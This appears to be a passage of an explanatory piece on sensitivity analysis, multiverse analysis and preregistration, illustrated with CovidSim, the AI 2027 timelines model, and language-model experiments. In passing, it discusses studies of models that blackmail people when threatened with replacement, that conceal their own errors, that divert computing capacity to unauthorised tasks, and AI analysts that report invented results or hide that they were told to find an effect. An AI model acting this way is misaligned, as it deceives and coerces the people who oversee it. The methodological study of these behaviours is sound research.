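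They found that 42% of the papers failed to explore the inputs properly. They say the share with inadequate methods could be as high as 65%, or just over 20% on the most generous assumption, that every model of unclear type was linear. So even this estimate depends heavily on a choice made in the analysis. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), from the Autonomous University of Barcelona's UABDivulga, had earlier reported that Saltelli found errors in 96% of published analyses. Different methods may explain part of the gap, since earlier work by some of the same researchers searched texts for the names of global techniques, which misses papers that use simpler ones. The later figures are probably more reliable because the reviewers read the papers, but they cover only influential work.

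### What did this reveal about CovidSim?

In March 2020, the UK government decided to suppress the coronavirus partly because of results from CovidSim, an Imperial College London epidemic simulation with 940 parameters. Researchers later consulted Imperial's team, tested 60 of these parameters and narrowed them down to the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios, varying all 19 together.

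In the scenario with stricter controls, the average number of predicted deaths was almost double the 9,500 that the program predicted at its standard settings. A few combinations of settings gave five or six times the original prediction. Relative to the average, the output was three times as uncertain as the inputs in this scenario, and twice as uncertain in the other. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much social distancing reduced contact, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. Interactions between parameters accounted for roughly 10% to 20%.

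The actual number of deaths fell outside even this wide range of predictions. The epidemic had probably started earlier than the simulation assumed. The researchers varied 19 parameters but held the starting conditions fixed, so their analysis couldn't correct an error in those conditions.

The large uncertainty about deaths doesn't necessarily undermine Imperial's main message that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. That message is about how policies compare, so testing it would require analyzing the difference in deaths between them. Some parameters that raise deaths under every policy might hardly affect which policy is best.

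### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support the date, the group published a simulation that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simulation forecasts a date and doesn't compare experimental conditions, but its creators still had to choose values for many free parameters.

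The group published two versions, and the dispute that followed mainly concerned the simpler one. It extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Each run works as follows:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain parameter from its assumed distribution.
2. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time with a median of 4.5 months.
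3. Calculate how long the horizon takes to reach the level required for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put this at 10 years, and Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

The forecast is the distribution of dates over many runs. In 45% of the runs, growth was faster than exponential, because each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In most of the others, the doubling time was constant before the adjustment for AI's help with research.

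If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a share α, the first n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Growth can never take longer than T/α, so with T = 4.5 and α = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long growth takes for different values of α, based on 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. It omits steps 4 and 5.

| Reduction with each doubling (α) | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
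|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The choice of α also changes how much other parameters matter. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Under exponential growth, the difference adds 28 months to the forecast, but at α = 15% it adds only 4 months. A researcher who tested the required horizon only on the faster curves would conclude that it matters little.

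### What did the critique find?

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the model had little empirical or conceptual support. Titotal pointed out that the original simulation fixed α, one of the most influential parameters, at 10%, with no uncertainty and no clear reason for that value.

The critique also showed that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

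AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, reasonably answers that if growth speeds up as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time. Changing only the starting horizon therefore produces a scenario the forecasters wouldn't consider plausible. The same problem can affect any sensitivity analysis that varies linked inputs independently, including a standard Sobol analysis.

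The 11 past data points were too few to show which curve was right. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, both fitted almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. Using six different curves, each with a plausible story behind it, titotal obtained dates for superhuman coders ranging from 2026 to never.

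### Code, parameter values and the choice of curve

The authors accepted some of the criticisms and rejected most of the others. They corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few they had noticed themselves. These corrections moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029, which roughly doubled the median wait measured from April 2025. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

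That shift combines different kinds of change, one of which was the correction of a coding error in how the simulation estimated AI's contribution to research. Lifland's median estimates were that AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used their geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The simulation therefore sped up research too early, and fixing this error alone moved the median by nine months.

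The error came to light when titotal ran the simulation backwards and found that it implied AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The forecasters say they would have noticed the mistake if they had run this check before publishing. Varying the parameters might also have exposed it, since Saltelli and colleagues observe that a global sensitivity analysis usually turns up errors in a model. But changing the ranges of the two speed-ups would not have fixed the formula connecting them.

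The value of α is a different kind of problem, because there was no correct value to copy into the code. Lifland later estimated, without looking at what the answers implied for the forecast, that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for tasks of hours to weeks and 30% easier for tasks of weeks to years. The authors still kept a single value for their next model, with a median of 8%, because they found no better curve that was comparably simple. Small changes in this value can shift the forecast a lot. According to METR, changing the equivalent parameter in that later model could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

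The authors also defended the faster-than-exponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45% of the weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential. They also think skills such as planning and correcting mistakes apply to long tasks of all kinds, which should make later doublings easier. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't show that it has already begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter. The authors concede that their original reasoning was underdeveloped.

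### Is an imperfect model better than none?

titotal thinks that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model like this, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid making assumptions about the timing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is implicitly betting on what the job market will look like for decades. The authors say that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. They compare their work to military wargames, which can prepare people for a conflict without predicting its course.

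This is a good defence of building the model and publishing its code, because nobody could have found a nine-month interpolation error in an intuition. It is a weaker defence of the particular date, because a precise median can make readers more confident than the underlying guesses justify. The forecasters have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

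### How the forecast changed afterwards

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the simulation in December 2025. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median for automated coding to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%.

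*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate forecasters would be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland saw the output of a simplified model before setting some of them.

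By November, the forecasts had moved much closer. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

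The original median of August 2027 may therefore be closer to the truth than the corrected one, even though the interpolation behind it was faulty. A coding error can cancel out another mistake, such as an overly cautious assumption, in which case fixing only the coding error makes the forecast worse. Correcting the code made the simulation represent its authors' assumptions more accurately, but only outside evidence could show whether those assumptions were right.

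### Ranges and structures are choices too

A sensitivity analysis covers only the values someone chose to try. In the short AI race with a large prize, regulation helps when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed gained by cutting corners. If the risk ranges from 0 to 100% and s ranges from 1 to 1.5, regulation helps in 54% of combinations. Extending the range for s to 3 lowers that share to 37%, and extending it to 5 lowers it to 27%. A team could therefore pick whichever range suited its argument. The two formulas don't depend on the range, so a map of where the conclusion holds is more informative than the percentage of settings that support it.

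Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust the ranges when an honest analysis gives an inconveniently wide spread of results. They ask modellers to be frank about where the ranges came from. Kwa describes the ranges in the METR model as educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. For *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asked leading language models for plausible parameter values and presented the results as exploratory. Readers can easily criticise these sources, but only because Kwa and Pinter disclosed them.

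Varying a model's parameters also doesn't test its structure. Pinter studies an economy in which firms' AI agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss for everyone. With one sector, firms can invest too much in AI capacity. In an example with two sectors, they invest too little in one of them, because expanding AI there changes prices in a way that discourages diversion in the other. Varying the parameters of the one-sector model could not have revealed this reversal, just as varying those of a model-collapse study would not test the assumption that new data replace the old.

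Researchers can turn some structural assumptions into inputs, for instance by adding a switch between two growth curves. For choices that have no natural scale, such as which outcome to count, they can list the options and run each as a separate version, as in multiverse analysis. In either case, they can test only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

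## What does multiverse analysis add?

Sensitivity analysis works best on numerical settings, but many choices in a study of AI risk are not numerical, such as the story in a staged scenario, the language model that acts in it, or the rule for counting refusals. Multiverse analysis can cover all of these. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, run the study under every sensible combination (called a specification), and report all the results instead of one.

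### Building a multiverse

Gelman and three colleagues introduced the name in 2016, when they reanalysed two studies of fertility, religion and politics. The first had found that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = .012). To get from the raw data to that result, the original researchers had made at least five choices that could reasonably have gone another way:

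| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as fertile | 5 |
| How to estimate the date of the next period | 2 |
| Which women count as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 180 combinations. Some were inconsistent, for example using a woman's reported cycle length to exclude her but a different, calculated length to estimate her dates. Removing those left 120. The finding was significant in only seven of them, or 6%, which is about what chance would produce. In the second study, which used a new sample, the same finding was significant in 88 of 210 specifications. Those results depended heavily on how the researchers classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner", a choice that a clearer question would have removed.

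In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a way to display and test such a set of results. A specification curve plots the estimates in order of size and shows below each one the options that produced it. If the largest estimates all come from one way of counting refusals, the reader can see that in the plot.

To test the whole curve, researchers compare it with the curves they would get if the treatment did nothing. One way to do this is as follows:

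1. Shuffle the labels that record which condition each run belonged to, so that any remaining difference is due to chance.
2. Run every specification on the shuffled data and record a summary, such as the median effect or the number of significant results.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Check how often the shuffled data give a summary as extreme as the real one.

The shuffling matters because specifications that reuse the same data share its random errors. If a sample shows an effect by chance, most of the 120 specifications may show it too, so even a large majority can be a coincidence. Software can automate the comparison. The documentation of specr, a package on the software site R-universe, shows the real curve plotted beside the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles of curves resampled with no effect. In a simulation where each specification gets its own runs, the random errors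 are independent, and a treatment with no effect should produce significant results in the predicted direction about 2.5% of the time.

A significant result for the whole curve is evidence only that the treatment has an effect in at least one specification. A strong effect in a minority of specifications could be enough to produce it. The median and range of the estimates are usually more informative.

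### How it differs from sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs. Multiverse analysis can also vary decisions researchers make after the simulation ends, such as which outcome to count and which responses to exclude.

The options in a multiverse also often have no order. Researchers can keep halving the gap between two disaster risks until they find where a conclusion flips, but two cover stories have no midpoint, so researchers have to run the simulation with each.

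The most important difference is that a Sobol analysis starts from an assumed probability distribution for each input, while a multiverse usually starts from a list of specifications with no probabilities attached. If 70% of the specifications support a claim, that does not mean the claim has a 70% chance of being true, because nobody has established that the specifications are equally likely to be right. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) discusses this mistake as the "illusion of probability". The alternative is to treat every result in the set as possible, however few specifications produce it. This is logically safer but less satisfying, since a single odd result then prevents a firm conclusion.

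### Vaccaro's 2,430 anchoring experiments

Vaccaro's anchoring demonstration is a full multiverse analysis of an experiment on language models. It combined nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive or no system prompt), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 specifications, but 1,215 sets of responses would be enough because the outlier rule only affects the analysis.

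The results range from negative to well above the human range, so Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick a few and report that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. The report would be accurate and would sound like a robustness check.

Such a trio would not be hard to find. Suppose that each family supplied three models, and that each model had a one-in-five chance of scoring in the human range at any given setting of the other choices, independently of the other models and settings. The chance that at least one of a family's three models does so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance that all three families provide one is 0.49³, or about 12%. A researcher who looked at 20 of the 270 settings would have a better than 90% chance of finding a matching trio. A reader can't judge the agreement of three models without knowing how many models and settings the researcher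 tried.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models are prone to anchoring. Some of the spread is probably not arbitrary. An incidental number may well have less influence than one the model has to compare with its own estimate. If so, the difference between delivery methods is a finding about anchoring. The choice of outlier rule is much closer to arbitrary.

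### Which choices matter most in a prompt?

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Crainic, Yee and Koh went further and measured how much each choice contributed. They had six language models act as survey respondents and answer three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of example answers in the prompt. They ran 600 of the 2,592 possible combinations.

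They measured the contribution of each choice with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in responses associated with that choice. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for the largest share, 16.0%, followed by the model at 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. A team that studied only gun control might therefore have focused on testing more framings, when it would have learned more on other subjects by testing more models.

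η² is closely related to the first-order Sobol index, and it has the same weakness. It depends on which options the researchers included, just as a Sobol index depends on the ranges. Adding one very slanted framing would probably raise the share for framing without any change in the models.

The partisan difference in the simulated answers had the same direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third. But on the well-posed questions, the difference was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as among real voters. Crainic and colleagues could detect this exaggeration only because they had human data for comparison. A multiverse analysis can't reveal an error that all its specifications share, so it doesn't replace validation.

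Running only a sample of the specifications makes multiverse analysis practical for staged scenarios. Six choices with three options each give 729 specifications, which would take 145,800 runs at 100 runs in each of two conditions. A random sample of 60 specifications would take 12,000 runs and would estimate the share that support a claim with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a finding that appears in almost all specifications from one that appears in only a small share, but the sample could easily miss a rare combination that reverses the result.

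### What happened when AI agents did the analysis?

A researcher who lists the options by hand can include only those they think of. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents make the choices instead. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and decided whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

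The researchers used three datasets. One covered red cards given to football players with darker and lighter skin, one came from METR's randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and one combined decades of ANES surveys to test whether television news affects how closely people's policy views match their ideology. Four language models analysed each dataset under five sets of instructions. A separate AI auditor read the transcripts and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

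Runs that passed still produced opposing conclusions. In the survey data, estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many background variables to adjust for and whether to pool the survey years. Human experts also disagree in this way. In an earlier project with the same football data, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Each agent received one of five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two told the agent to look for supporting evidence, and the stronger of these told it to maximise that evidence and not to mention this in the report. Agents given the strongest version declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was probably false, by 34 percentage points in the survey data and 66 points in the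 programming trial. Telling agents the hypothesis was probably true rather than probably false made a modest difference.

Actively searching for support therefore moved the verdicts much more than holding a prior belief did. Bertran and colleagues note that studies of human analysts also found only a weak link between prior beliefs and results. The comparison has limits, because a language model told to exaggerate is more like a scientist who asks an AI assistant to "find the effect", an increasingly common way to analyse data, than like one who hopes to be right.

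Auditing narrowed the gap in verdicts but did not close it. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instructions and 21% of the sceptical ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and it rejected a smaller share of its own runs (18%) than of any other model's. Those runs may have been better, but an auditor from another developer would have been a stronger check.

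Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football project and let them fill in whatever it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the choices left open made little difference in that case. The same test would suit simulation papers. If several agents rebuilt a simulated AI race from its published description and got different results, the description would be missing something important.

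### Which specifications belong in the set?

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, sympathetic critics who have each worked on multiverse analysis, think it works well for criticizing an existing study. For that purpose, the set of specifications only has to contain analyses that the original researchers might plausibly have done. The 2016 reanalysis, for example, took many of its options from the fertility researchers' own earlier papers. Using a multiverse to settle a question is much harder, because someone has to decide which specifications deserve to be included.

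Two specifications can both be reasonable and still answer different questions, so Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A traveler’s guide to the multiverse*, argue for combining only those that are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. Interchangeability can be hard to judge. In one study in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), language models simulated American voters from personal profiles. A shorter version of the profile kept details such as age, education and church attendance but left out explicitly political ones. Predicting someone's vote is arguably a different task when the profile includes their politics, so a difference in accuracy between the two versions would not mean that the result is fragile.

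The blackmail scenario raises the same issue, because researchers have to decide what they are claiming before they can list which versions to include. Rewording an email without changing its meaning is an arbitrary choice. But if the claim is that models blackmail people when they have no alternative, making the chief executive reachable changes what is being tested, because it may give the model an alternative. If the claim is that models blackmail people whenever they face replacement, both versions belong in the set.

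Rohrer and colleagues describe several disputes that depended on whether the analyses addressed the same question. In a large multiverse analysis in political science, results appeared to vary enormously with the choice of model. Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it after fixing a precise question and found that much of the variation came from models that did not suit that question. A reanalysis of the 29-team football study likewise found much less disagreement among analyses that plausibly addressed the same question. Bertran and colleagues gave every agent the same quantity to estimate, which removes one source of this problem, though some of their agents still adjusted for different variables.

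A multiverse analysis also may not persuade anyone who disagrees with its choice of analyses. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used specification curves to argue that the link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues then ran their own on the same datasets, focusing on girls and social media, and concluded that the link is substantial. Both groups reported many analyses, but they disagreed about which ones were relevant.

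### How padding changes the share

A small invented example shows how much the list can matter. A team tests whether a threat of replacement makes a model more likely to blackmail somebody. It has three wordings of the threat, two graders and two rules for refusals, which makes 12 specifications. The first two wordings give a significant increase in all eight of their specifications, and the third gives none. Now suppose somebody adds to the set:

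| Specifications in the set | Support the claim | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original set | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| With four near-copies of the first wording | 24 | 28 | 86% |
| With a repeat of all 12 using only ten runs per condition, one of which is significant | 9 | 24 | 38% |
| With two wordings in which the model never learns of the affair | 8 | 20 | 40% |

The model behaves the same way throughout. Including the near-copies counts one result several times. The repeats usually miss a real effect because ten runs are too few. In the last row, the model has no secret to use as leverage, so the added specifications could never have shown an increase. A defender of the claim could choose the second row, and a critic could choose either of the last two.

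If the researchers reported the range of effects instead of the share, the near-copies would not matter, because they add no new result. The other additions would still affect the range. Estimates from ten runs are very noisy and would stretch it, and the wordings without the affair would add an effect of zero. The researchers need a reason for including each option, whichever summary they use. They would also learn more by asking why the third wording behaves differently than by arguing about whether the true share is 67% or 40%.

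### What the critics and the 2026 guide recommend

These problems don't make it any better to report a single specification. A paper that does so has also chosen which specifications to include, and readers can't see what the others would have shown. Rohrer and colleagues still consider the multiverse a valuable way to think about analyses that could have gone differently. They object when researchers run every combination to avoid deciding what their question is or what they assume about causes.

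In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) try to make the selection of specifications more systematic. They first ask whether each complete specification would be defensible on its own, for instance as the only one in a paper under peer review. The whole combination has to be defensible, since two options that are sensible separately may make no sense together. They then ask whether the defensible specifications are equivalent by a stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. In a memory test, for example, the share of correct answers and a score that corrects for guessing habits are both common, but they measure different abilities.

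The second step depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to know why published studies disagree should keep every specification those studies might have used, but if they want to know whether one particular effect is robust, they should remove the specifications that test something else or put them in a separate multiverse. Short and colleagues let researchers decide what to do when they can't tell whether two specifications are equivalent, depending partly on whether the work is exploratory. They also ask researchers to decide on and document any exclusions in advance, with reasons, so that they can't easily drop an inconvenient specification after seeing its result.

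The guide still requires judgment, since Short and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for defensibility and equivalence are themselves researcher degrees of freedom. Some of the researchers they cite doubt that two ways of processing data can ever be strictly equivalent. But a written criterion gives critics something specific to dispute, which they don't have when a paper describes its options only as "reasonable".

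Choosing which specifications to include will matter more as AI makes the computing and coding easier. In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman observes that it is already easy to give a paper to an AI agent and have it generate a multiverse of the analysis. She sees no reason to expect people to agree on a list of specifications more easily than on a single one. An agent could produce thousands of versions of a blackmail scenario overnight, but somebody would still have to decide which ones test the claim.

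## What does preregistration fix, and what does it leave open?

Researchers who run a multiverse analysis still have to choose which specifications to include, and they can be tempted to choose after seeing which ones help their case. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers write down their hypotheses, design and analysis before they collect any data, and deposit the document in a public registry that records the date.

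### What a preregistration contains

A typical preregistration states the hypotheses, the conditions, the number of participants or runs, the main outcome, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it fixes the analyst's choices φ before the data y exist, so the choice of test can't depend on the results. It can fix a simulation's operating point in the same way. Researchers may still depart from the plan, but readers can find the departures by comparing the plan with the paper. For instance, Pawel and colleagues' protocol for AINET listed the elastic net as a comparison method, so leaving it out later would have been easy to notice.

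Medicine adopted preregistration first. As Vaccaro recounts, the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists mostly use OSF Registries, run by the Center for Open Science, or a shorter form called AsPredicted.

In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, including a null result. Reviewers can therefore object to an odd operating point while the team can still change it.

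### Does it change results in psychology?

Vaccaro writes that preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three comparisons, two of which fit that description well. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

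In the third comparison, Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. By contrast, they found no clear difference in effect sizes or in the share of positive results, but the preregistered studies had larger samples.

None of these comparisons is an experiment, and researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or for repeating other people's work. The large gap for registered reports may also come mostly from journals' promise to publish null results. The evidence that preregistration alone reduces exaggeration is therefore mixed, which is a reason to look closely at what a plan must contain.

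### Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents

An ordinary form has no place for a system prompt or a token limit. Vaccaro's 2026 template adds fields for choices of this kind.

| Field | What researchers record | What it makes harder to do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and access date, or the exact file for a downloadable model | Switching to a version that behaves as hoped |
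| Settings | Temperature, seeds, token limits, timeouts and retries | Giving one condition more room to reason |
| Prompts | The full text, including any examples | Rewording after seeing results |
| Scoring | Main outcome, the grading model and its instructions, treatment of refusals | Choosing the scoring rule that shows an effect |
| Analysis | Statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Choosing the test that gives significance |
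| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and parameter range to be tried, with a promise to report all of them | Testing six models and reporting three |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the team tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses | Presenting a long search as a first attempt |

The exact model version matters because a provider can change the model without changing its name. Vaccaro also recommends saving all inputs and outputs, since the model's behaviour may change even when the version number stays the same.

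The pilot history is the most useful addition for research on AI risk. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one. This is acceptable, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have picked the prompt that produced the expected pattern. If Anthropic's blackmail study had included a pilot history, readers could have learned about the "hundreds of prompts" from the study itself instead of from a researcher's comment elsewhere.

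When researchers preregister a study, they have to confirm that data collection hasn't started. They can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change, and they can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

### How can a plan allow tuning?

A team often can't know in advance whether its scenario will produce a floor or ceiling effect. Vaccaro's template therefore allows staged designs, in which the plan contains a rule for adjusting the experiment after a pilot. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

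Such a rule lets researchers avoid floor and ceiling effects without tuning on the difference between conditions, but only if the pilot leaves out the treatment, as Liu and colleagues' baseline runs did. Vaccaro's example doesn't specify whether the pilot includes the treatment. Suppose half the pilot runs do, the model never blackmails anyone in the control condition, and the rule is to add pressure until blackmail occurs in 20% of all pilot runs. Blackmail then has to occur in 40% of the treatment runs, so the rule amounts to tuning until the conditions differ by 40 percentage points. Registering the rule would disclose this tuning but wouldn't make it harmless.

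Here is how a better rule might look in a study of whether the threat of replacement makes a language model hide its own mistakes:

1. **Hypothesis.** An email announcing that the model will be replaced makes it more likely to conceal an accounting error it has made.
2. **Pilot.** Run the condition without the email 100 times on each of the five attached stories. Do not run the condition with the email.
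3. **Choice of story.** Use the story in which the concealment rate is closest to 40%. If no story gives a rate between 10% and 90%, stop and report that.
4. **Main experiment.** Change nothing else. Set the pilot runs aside and collect 400 new runs per condition at temperature 1, with new seeds.
5. **Scoring.** Use the attached grading instructions and the named version of the grader. Count refusals and unreadable answers as "did not conceal", and report how many there were in each condition.
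6. **Conclusion.** Report the difference in percentage points and the odds ratio, with 95% intervals. Claim an increase if the whole interval for the difference is above zero. Claim that any effect is small if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

With 400 runs per condition, the interval extends at most about 7 points on either side of the estimate. If the email has no effect, the team will wrongly claim an increase about 2.5% of the time, no matter how many stories it piloted.

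The chosen story may still be unrepresentative. A baseline near 40% also makes a large difference in percentage points more likely, so the plan also requires the odds ratio.

Ruiqi Zhao used a rule of this type in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which tested whether a model does worse on the same early steps of an arithmetic task when the task is longer. Zhao wrote the rule for choosing task lengths before moving to a second model. At least 95% of trial runs on the 48-step task got the first 24 steps right, so under the rule the experiment compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps instead. On 100 new problems, the share of runs with the first 48 steps correct was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step task.

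Chance in the trial runs can't explain that result, because the main experiment used new problems. But the trial runs used the longer of the two original tasks, where a score of 95% meant the difference could be at most 5 points. Following the rule therefore moved the experiment away from a setting where the effect had to be small. The 31.5-point difference is a fair estimate of the effect at the lengths used in the main experiment, but it is a poor guide to the effect at shorter lengths.

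### A preregistered study of safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a detailed example of preregistration in AI safety, including what can go wrong. Gringras examines whether a model's safety scores change when developers put it inside a scaffold, a program that adds steps around the model, such as splitting up a task or having the model criticise its own answer. The study uses standard safety tests instead of an invented scenario, but it involves many of the same choices.

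Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusing the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained.

Two of the scaffolds each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points. Both changes were statistically significant because the sample was large, but Gringras had preregistered a 2-point margin for treating a change as practically equivalent to none, and both fell within it. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could have presented them as evidence of either harm or safety.

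The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). It splits each question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Most of these copies never saw the multiple-choice options. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested this way, and none for the fifth.

The average also hid opposite effects on individual models. Map-reduce changed the overall sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A team that preregistered only one of these models would have honestly reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other model's.

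### How much did the format and the scoring matter?

The missing options led Gringras to compare multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, using five models.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
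| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, except on the facts about AI, where the difference was not significant. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones. The differences therefore reflect the whole measuring procedure and don't show that models become safer when they write freely.

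Scoring affected some secondary findings even more. Gringras had registered a language model as the judge of whether a response was a refusal, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek looked 14.2 points worse on one measure under the phrase search, but 3.6 points better under the judge. Only a fall in needless refusals was similar under both methods, at 15.3 and 13.7 points.

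Gringras used the other method despite the plan, but the plan showed that this was a departure and gave a reason to return to the planned method that didn't depend on which results looked better. Without a plan, switching scoring methods after publication could easily have looked like another search for favorable results.

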